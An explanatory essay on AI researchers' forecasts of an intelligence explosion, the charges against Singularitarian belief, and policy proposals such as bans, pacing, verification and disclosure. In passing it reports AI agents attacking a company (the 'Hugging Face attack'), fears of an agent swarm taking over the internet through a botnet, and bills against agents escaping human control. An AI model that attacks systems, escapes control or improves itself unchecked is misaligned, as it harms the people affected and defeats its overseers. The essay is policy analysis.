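The two dates from AI Impacts' fourth round are 56 years apart, although they describe nearly the same event. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing "all tasks" than one working as a surgeon or a judge. The claim that "researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" is true for only one way of asking the question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledged this, describing its headline date at the time as "biasedly not including" the answers about labour.

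The headline date also comes from an average of the respondents' forecasts and is not a typical researcher's answer. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half for the probability in 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. This method can produce a middling date even when the field is divided. If half the respondents were certain that the machines would arrive by 2030 and the other half that they would not arrive before 2100, the average would stay at 50 per cent for seventy years.

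Researchers are that divided on some questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven, so if the proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude announced in November holds up, AI has already played a large part in solving one. Reporting only the median would have hidden the optimists' confidence and the low estimates that may prove wrong.

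The same panel considered three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The survey had no option for anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario.

Cybernews asked about a mild form of self-improvement, in which a system only has to help create a better version of itself that can continue with less human involvement. A researcher could reasonably say that Claude already does this at Anthropic while agreeing with METR that people still make the most important contributions. So the 26 per cent did not necessarily mean that Good's loop had started. More than half of the same researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the share at 70 per cent for superintelligence. Cybernews also surveyed only 103 researchers, so even if it had picked them at random, the true figure behind the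 26 per cent could easily be anywhere from 18 to 35 per cent.

Questions about danger are just as sensitive to wording. In AI Impacts' fourth round, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Yet when a survey led by University College London asked researchers an open question about what worried them, extinction was not among the top ten concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent named it as their greatest worry. The samples differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But people who really believed there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction would probably mention it unprompted. Researchers may have made up some of the percentages because they were asked for a number.

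### Who answers, and who doesn't

Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its fourth survey round replied, so self-selection could have skewed the results considerably. If 30 per cent of researchers took the Singularity seriously and were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about it, they would supply 46 per cent of the answers.

Fisher and Severini think this problem gave the movement's ideas undeserved respectability. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on expert surveys. But about 68 per cent of respondents to the main survey came from conferences its organisers had run. If many of them had already absorbed Singularitarian ideas, Bostrom was relying on Kurzweil's conclusion, restated as a survey result.

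AI Impacts draws on a much broader group, but critics have made a similar complaint about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round may have been biased towards alarm, and pointed to its links with effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction from AI as a leading concern. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated the method because of misunderstandings. Her team paid respondents in 2023 and kept the invitations vague about the subject, which should have attracted people with no special interest in it.

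Selection can also bias the results the other way, and nobody can say which bias is larger. The survey finds researchers through their publications, and the leading AI companies publish less than they used to. Portfolio reports that these companies' staff, who are the people most likely to expect fast progress, are therefore probably under-represented.

### Company staff and academics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. These results can't be generalized to the whole field, because the team invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence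 explosion" and others through personal contacts.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why the two groups disagree. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could remove. One PhD student doubted that language models would produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will.

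The two groups also work under different pressures. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, and one contrasted this with universities, where people feared losing funding if they raised it. A different PhD student said that academics who discussed it risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". But interviewees also pointed out that committed believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have to impress investors. A professor from China said that most people there think an explosion is impossible or far off, and that Chinese companies just want to make money from applications. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that the belief depends partly on where people work.

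Being close to the technology could make people believe or doubt. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51 per cent of researchers called AGI inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The survey concluded that "distance lends enchantment", because it found more uncertainty among researchers than among the powerful people who dominate the public debate. Yet several company researchers told Field and colleagues that closeness had convinced them. One had watched argument after argument against rapid progress prove false.

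Company staff have better evidence in one respect, because they see models months before anyone else, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on unreleased models. But they also chose to work there, and many own shares, so interviews can't show how much these factors shape their views compared with what they have seen. People who have left the companies might help, because they have seen some of the evidence and no longer draw a salary there. The former company researchers in the study had mixed views.

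### The charge that it is a religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he found that both describe the present world as deeply flawed and expect a decisive break in history, after which people will live for ever in perfected bodies. In the modern version, an uploaded mind replaces the resurrected body.

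The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn read Kurzweil after losing the evangelical faith she grew up in, and recognised in his work much of what she had left behind. Her book *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) connects the Singularitarians with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought that evolution was drawing all minds together towards a final union with God. Fisher and Severini say there may be a direct historical link between them.

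Kurzweil has said much that such critics can quote. He traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, calls the growth of order the purpose of the universe, and expects intelligence to fill it eventually. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Some believers have worried about "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who failed to help create it. It resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they stand to lose so much if they wrongly disbelieve.

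Kurzweil replies that his predictions come from data on computing. A better reply is that the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but astronomers later found evidence for what we now call the Big Bang. Good's argument likewise depends on whether machines can keep improving machines, not on anyone's wish to live for ever.

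Armstrong and Sotala found that past predictions did not cluster just before the forecasters' own deaths, which counts against the idea that believers were simply hoping to be saved. The fact that many believers expect extinction is a weaker argument against the comparison with religion, because religious apocalypses include destruction as well as paradise. The comparison best fits Kurzweil's account of the universe's purpose, which no measurement could count against. It fits Daniel Kokotajlo poorly, because he gives probabilities and dates and has revised them in both directions.

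### The charge that it is an ideology

In 2024 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements first made AGI a goal and inherited their ambitions from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Fisher and Severini summarise the charge as being that techno-optimism owes less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism.

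The history matters because the people who fund and build a technology decide what it is for. A movement that cares most about the far future may pay too little attention to the workers and users its products harm now. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a defined use, and nobody can do that for a system meant to do everything.

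But the bundle puts bitter opponents under one label. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate AI and has dismissed people who fear it as naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. Shared ancestry can't explain why they recommend opposite things. Many people who take an intelligence explosion seriously, including Hinton and Barto, came to AI through ordinary academic research. Hinton attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and says he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed". Believers' values, even if objectionable, also don't affect how much AI systems would speed up research.

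### The charge that it serves the companies

The Star reported in March 2025 that many researchers regarded the companies' claims about AGI as marketing spin. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors' expectations is the key to raising it. Andreessen sees a different motive: strict rules could protect established companies from new competitors by turning them into a government-approved cartel. On either account, a chief executive can profit from talking about superintelligence whether or not it is coming.

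Believers can answer that the idea is much older than the AI business. Good wrote about it in 1965, and the Singularity Institute had no product to sell in 2000. Some of today's warnings are also awkward for AI companies. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic because he feared humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Doubters have interests too, since academics who dismiss the Singularity avoid the risk of being seen as cranks.

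None of this clears the chief executives of the charge, but it is more convincing against particular claims, such as an announcement of AGI on launch day, than against the belief as a whole.

### The disagreements that aren't about technology

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AGI will transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil call the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom call it probable. Weak skeptics make long-range predictions of their own but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

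Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree mostly about philosophy and history, and that a better understanding of how AI works wouldn't settle the dispute. One disagreement is over whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and how we would know. Another is over how much history a forecaster should use. Kurzweil starts with the Big Bang, while Acemoglu won't look more than ten years ahead. The camps also disagree about whether new ideas remove obstacles to progress faster than new obstacles appear. If they do, growth accelerates; otherwise, it holds steady or stagnates.

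The doubters' reading of history is no more reliable than the believers'. Theodore Modis, a physicist who has argued for years that Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. US internet use is now around 92 per cent and still rising. Economists have found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests stagnation, but the figure comes from research done by people. If AI can double the effective number of researchers more often than every 13 years, it could more than make up for the decline.

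Fisher and Severini's January 2025 study describes the argument over 2045 better than the argument over 2027. Researchers can measure whether a machine has trained a better model without deciding whether it truly thinks. A forecast for 2027 also falls well within Acemoglu's ten-year period. METR and the companies can now try to measure whether progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. People must still judge how much weight to give two years of fast progress against a long history of trends that levelled off.

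Their warning about self-fulfilling belief, which builds on Vinge's point about competition, has held up better. If enough companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, they will spend whatever it takes to get there first, and that spending may make the forecast come true even if AGI was never inevitable.

### What would change their minds?

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which Altman had compared to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. It got top benchmark scores, but many users were disappointed. Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the predictions of doom had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had effectively been disproved. Both treated one disappointing product as a test of a theory about research. About a year later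 METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what milestones they expected, or what evidence would considerably change their views. More than a year has passed, so some of the answers can now be checked.

| Evidence named in August–September 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | Reportedly met on METR's tests |
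| AI wins mathematics contests or discovers new algorithms | Met for contests |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code without an error | Close, on projects that a computer can check |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Anthropic's heaviest users say so; METR measured about a doubling for the company |
| Companies no longer need researchers | Not met |

Doubters should concede that anyone who said in 2025 that week-long tasks were far off was wrong. But all of these milestones concern how much AI can do, and a doubter could accept every one and still deny that AI's improvements will speed up further improvements. The milestones are also all signs that automated research is arriving, and a believer who names only signs of arrival can always say that they haven't appeared yet.

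The best evidence against the believers would be AI automating research without speeding up progress. Suppose AI led 80 per cent of the research at a leading company for two years, with plenty of chips, and the company's models improved no faster than before. That would mean problems were getting harder as quickly as AI added researchers, and the case for an explosion from software alone would be very weak, however impressive the models were.

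Dated forecasts can also serve as a test if both sides commit to them. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance that an AI able to replace a company's software engineers would exist by April 2030. A doubter might give it 10 per cent. A reader who trusted the two equally at the start should then favour Kokotajlo by nine to one if the system arrives in time, and the doubter by nine to one if it doesn't. The two would have to agree beforehand on what counts as replacing an engineer, and on how to treat a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, so that the loser couldn't use either as an excuse.

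Doubters should say what they would accept as the loop itself. A fair standard would be an AI system that trains a better successor on a fixed supply of chips and without human direction. That successor would then have to do the same in less time, and so would the next. Outsiders would have to check each round. Even this would not prove that growth will continue, because feedback can be strong for a while and then fade, but it would be far better evidence than any benchmark. But waiting for it could leave very little time to act, as Li and colleagues' example of the ideal observer shows.

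Some people on each side hold a position that no test could disprove. Some believers say the Singularity is inevitable but give no date, so no delay counts against their claim. Skeptics who say machines cannot be intelligent by definition would not accept anything a machine did as evidence. Both positions can fairly be called faith, though few of the people now arguing about 2027 hold either.

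## What do they want governments to do?

People who expect the Singularity rarely use the word when they ask politicians for something. They talk about superintelligence, frontier AI and automated AI research, which lawmakers can try to define. Jack Clark, who spoke of the Singularity to finance officials in Bangkok, is an exception. Critics are more likely to bring the word up. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa complained that Anthropic was "flirting with the idea of the singularity".

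What people ask for depends mainly on how soon they expect superintelligence and whether they think anyone could control it.

| Demand | When they expect superintelligence | What they fear if governments do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or halt it | Perhaps within a few years | People lose control, and nobody knows how to prevent that |
| Pace it | Within a few years | Safety work falls too far behind to catch up |
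| Watch it | Unsure | Outsiders learn of a danger too late |
| Prepare society | Within years or decades | AI works as intended, but many people lose their income or influence |
| Go faster | Soon enough to matter | A rival country gets there first |
| Regulate present harms | Not in the foreseeable future, if ever | Companies and governments misuse the AI they already have |

Many people support more than one of these measures. Dario Amodei, for example, has published proposals for pacing AI development, watching the companies that build AI, and supporting people who lose their jobs to it.

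### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules for reviewing models. A company that evaded the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

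Their definition covers AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to superintelligence. It doesn't specify which people or how many tasks. Some of today's models might already be illegal under a loose reading, while a strict reading would let a company automate AI research with a system that was poor at everything else. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", for which there is no agreed test.

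The sponsors of a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence say they are holding the companies to their own promises. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, but none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise.

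In March, Sanders had already introduced a less direct measure in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would limit the supply of computing power, but existing data centres would keep running. Self-improvement could continue in those centres if AI researchers can keep improving software without more chips.

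Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel, that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. Member countries would cap the size of training runs, open large collections of AI chips to inspection and restrict some research.

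Such plans depend on chips because training a leading model takes huge numbers of them, and few companies can make them. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes systems that stop running unless they keep receiving a licence signal. It also describes cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power that went into a model. But a cap on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a model that needed eight times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in three years. MIRI would therefore restrict research too, although research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre.

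In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. In response to the argument about China, Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about extinction and that Americans should not give up on an agreement so early. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, wants to stop the training of new frontier models immediately and then negotiate.

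Amodei's objection is stronger against Fithian's order of events and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill than against a treaty that binds everyone from the start. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries. If he wouldn't, China is not his real reason for opposing a pause.

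### Buying time

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They warned that automated research could push AI's capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not yet ask it to slow anything down.

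They want government help because of competition. A company that waits three months while its rivals carry on may lose customers and staff, and the rivals' models will be as dangerous as before. So even if every company would prefer a slower race, each has good reason not to slow down first. The signatories say countries face the same pressure. One of them, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

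In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet.

Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers used it to study today's models. He proposed three steps:

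1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

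Sam Altman backed the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed it but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back releases. Withholding a model from the public would do little to slow an intelligence explosion, because the company could still use it to build the next model.

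On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. The newest is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would require a company to wait before using a significantly better model to improve future models. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026), reports that he suggested 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, and compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

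An explosion depends on rounds of improvement getting ever shorter, and a fixed wait prevents this. The table shows how many generations of AI could build on one another in a year if each had to wait before helping to develop the next.

| Wait | If building each generation takes four months | If it takes two weeks | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 26 | No limit |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 13 | 26 |
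| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4 |

The wait has the most effect when AI makes the rest of the work fast. But progress would still be fast. Six generations in a year, each twice as capable as the last, would multiply capability by 64. A company could also keep using its older models for research during the wait, or make many improvements that are each too small to count as "significantly greater".

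Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei's fifth principle partly addresses this concern by requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models. How much that would slow them depends on the thresholds, which nobody has written yet.

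Pacing could also erase a lead over China. Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. If an American company had to wait 60 to 90 days twice a year and made no progress during the waits, it would lose four to six months a year to a Chinese rival that never slowed down. A six-month lead would then be gone in 12 to 18 months. The real loss would be smaller, because work would continue during the waits.

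Amodei would protect the lead by other means, including tighter controls on chip exports, blocks on China's remote use of data centres and better protection against theft (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Security matters even to people who oppose pacing, because a company gains little by racing ahead if a rival can copy its models.

### How could anyone check?

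Fortune (2026) pointed out that a slowdown can last only if someone can verify it and enforce the same rules on every company at the same time. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it limits. A very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. A limit on automated research is harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers or run AI systems that do research, and the two uses look much alike from outside the building. Inspectors would have to see what the models were working on. Amodei therefore starts with evaluators inside the companies, whom he compares to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

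According to Mowshowitz, companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If American companies are reluctant to show their work to American evaluators, Chinese companies are unlikely to show theirs to foreign inspectors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the group's long-term plan puts an international agreement first. Domestic rules would at least give inspectors practice.

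### Seeing inside the companies

Rules on testing and disclosure require less agreement about the future. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier AI to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before an airline can use them. It proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government have the power to block a model that failed. In November, Amodei added that companies should assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.

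Internal use matters because an intelligence explosion would begin before any product went on sale. A law that applies only at release would come too late.

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is revising the FRONTIER Act along similar lines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. A useful disclosure would probably include the share of research that AI leads, the computing power devoted to it and any measured speed-up. METR saw such evidence at Anthropic, but the company removed most of it from the public report. A law could require companies to show this evidence to a regulator without revealing it to competitors.

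Companies can formally meet such a duty without being candid. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from Anthropic's safety reports. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its working policy. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think audits may even do harm, because scientists can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be and companies might carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

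That is a serious objection to licensing models one by one, but a weak one to incident reports. An investigator can establish that a model broke into another company last month without being able to predict what it will do. Reports of real failures would also help researchers develop the missing tests. But the reports can't guarantee enough warning, since even Li and colleagues' ideal observer recognised the explosion very late.

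### Income, ownership and institutions

Some proposals are for a world where AI works as its owners intend. In his June essay, Amodei separated help for people changing jobs from support for a society that needs much less human labour. He would start with better statistics on job losses, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance. If a worker's pay fell from $80,000 to $50,000, for example, insurance covering half the loss would pay her $15,000 a year for a while.

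If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thinks governments might need to pay a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the companies that profit or by higher taxes on capital gains. He also suggests universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments. These would make people part-owners of whatever is growing, rather than leaving them dependent on what each government decides to pay.

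Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of the country's output. Amodei argues that rapid growth would create the tax base, but governments would still have to tax companies and investors who could move their profits abroad. Promising the payments before the growth arrives would be reckless, but legislators could decide in advance what would trigger them. Amodei also cautions that money would not give people purpose, a problem he thinks society must solve without much help from policy.

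Institutions may also need to work faster. Medicines typically take seven or eight years to get through trials and approval, and Amodei fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm regulators. Although he favors regulating AI itself, he wants drug regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting computer simulations in place of some animal or human tests.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a wider case for preparation in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025). They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, forcing many hard decisions at once, such as who may claim resources in space and whether digital minds have rights. They argue against waiting for a superintelligent adviser that could handle such questions better than we can, because some decisions will come before it exists, and whoever controls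 it may by then have no reason to share power.

### The case for going faster

President Trump rejects pacing. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has signed executive orders to limit state regulation. TVW reports that he prefers a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. His March framework for Congress covered matters such as child protection, electricity prices and copyright, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

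Delay also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. Amodei says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Rules also burden small companies more than large ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and keep others out. He also asks who would restrain the regulators once they could switch AI off. Amodei wants a defined legal process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but how well it worked would depend on the officials running it.

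The argument that China must not be first depends heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion. If progress is gradual, coming second by six months matters little, as it has with most technologies. In an intelligence explosion, six months could be decisive, but developers would also have the least time to check whether they could control the result, and a country would not benefit from building an AI that nobody controls. The case for racing is therefore most convincing if the explosion is real and control is easy.

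Amodei's plan combines a call for pacing with export controls. According to Alberto, China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US and Chinese governments use their existing talks to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which wouldn't require either side to slow down first.

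People who want light rules often also want pre-emption, a federal law that stops states from making their own rules. Companies would then deal with a single standard instead of fifty. But if Congress set no standard, pre-emption would leave a gap, and if it set a weak one, no state could strengthen it. Amodei says federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The revised FRONTIER Act would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict.

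### Laws for the AI that exists

People who reject the premise, such as Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, worry more about how companies and officials use AI now, and many want laws against those uses. Yann LeCun told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will increasingly decide what information people see. On his view, a licensing system designed to prevent a machine takeover could strengthen the companies he worries about.

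Laws against present harms usually regulate how a system is used, regardless of how capable it is. A privacy law can limit what an employer collects about its workers, and the European Union's AI Act already bans social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Lawmakers can write such rules without making forecasts, and courts have long experience of judging whether a product injured someone. These rules would do little about a model that a company uses only for its own research, but people who think self-improvement is hype don't see that as a problem.

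### What makes sense either way

A government that doesn't know whom to believe can ask whether a measure would still be worthwhile if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Protecting models from theft would be worthwhile, because today's models can already help a hostile state attack computer networks. So would incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers, because companies have had failures they took time to notice or explain. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks several of these measures could win large majorities in both American parties.

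Other measures impose little burden unless the problem they address occurs. Wage insurance pays out only when people's pay falls. A mandatory wait would barely affect a company that trains one much better model a year, but it would seriously restrain one that could train a new model every two weeks.

An immediate pause would delay the benefits of AI even if no intelligence explosion was coming. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's fear of a takeover within a year could reasonably accept that delay, but someone who agrees with the superforecasters of 2022, who thought extinction from AI very unlikely this century, probably wouldn't.

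Preparing for a pause costs much less than pausing. Wiblin expects another shocking incident to make politicians far more willing to act, and wants people to draft good laws before it happens. Work on verification needs to start even earlier, because the weeks after a disaster won't be enough time for engineers to invent a reliable way to check what is running in another country's data centres. If nobody ever needs to verify a pause, governments will have wasted some money on research into chips and auditing.

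## How do they lobby, and with what effect?

People who expect superintelligence soon now reach politicians through most of the channels other lobbies use. By early December 2026 the House of Representatives had a caucus on AI safety, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But Congress had passed none of the main laws requested by people who expect superintelligence soon or by those who want lighter rules. It is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved, because in the same year AI agents attacked a real company and voters turned against data centres, either of which could also have influenced politicians.

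### Warnings from experts

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the alarm was loudest among the people who had designed the technology, and that the world must take them seriously. He favoured an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, but he had no power to create it. In August 2025 the UN's member states settled for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, neither of which can restrict what a company builds. Because the statement contained no specific request, it was easy to sign, and governments could welcome it without doing much.

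Private briefings give politicians a chance to ask questions. Bernie Sanders, whom Axios called the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, arranged one at the Capitol on 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

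Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reports that he said this during the briefing, while SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* and Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, report that he said it afterwards. He pointed out that forecasts of superintelligence had fallen from decades to a few years and that AI was now designing better AI. These are reasons for urgency, but the one-year deadline was his own judgement and doesn't follow from them.

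Sanders had invited both parties to the briefing, but SBS reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. The briefing therefore probably reached few people who weren't already worried. Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior species deserved serious attention, though he doubted that Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. He asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his own bill, which was meant to stop AI agents escaping human control. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, and one objection is enough to block such a request.

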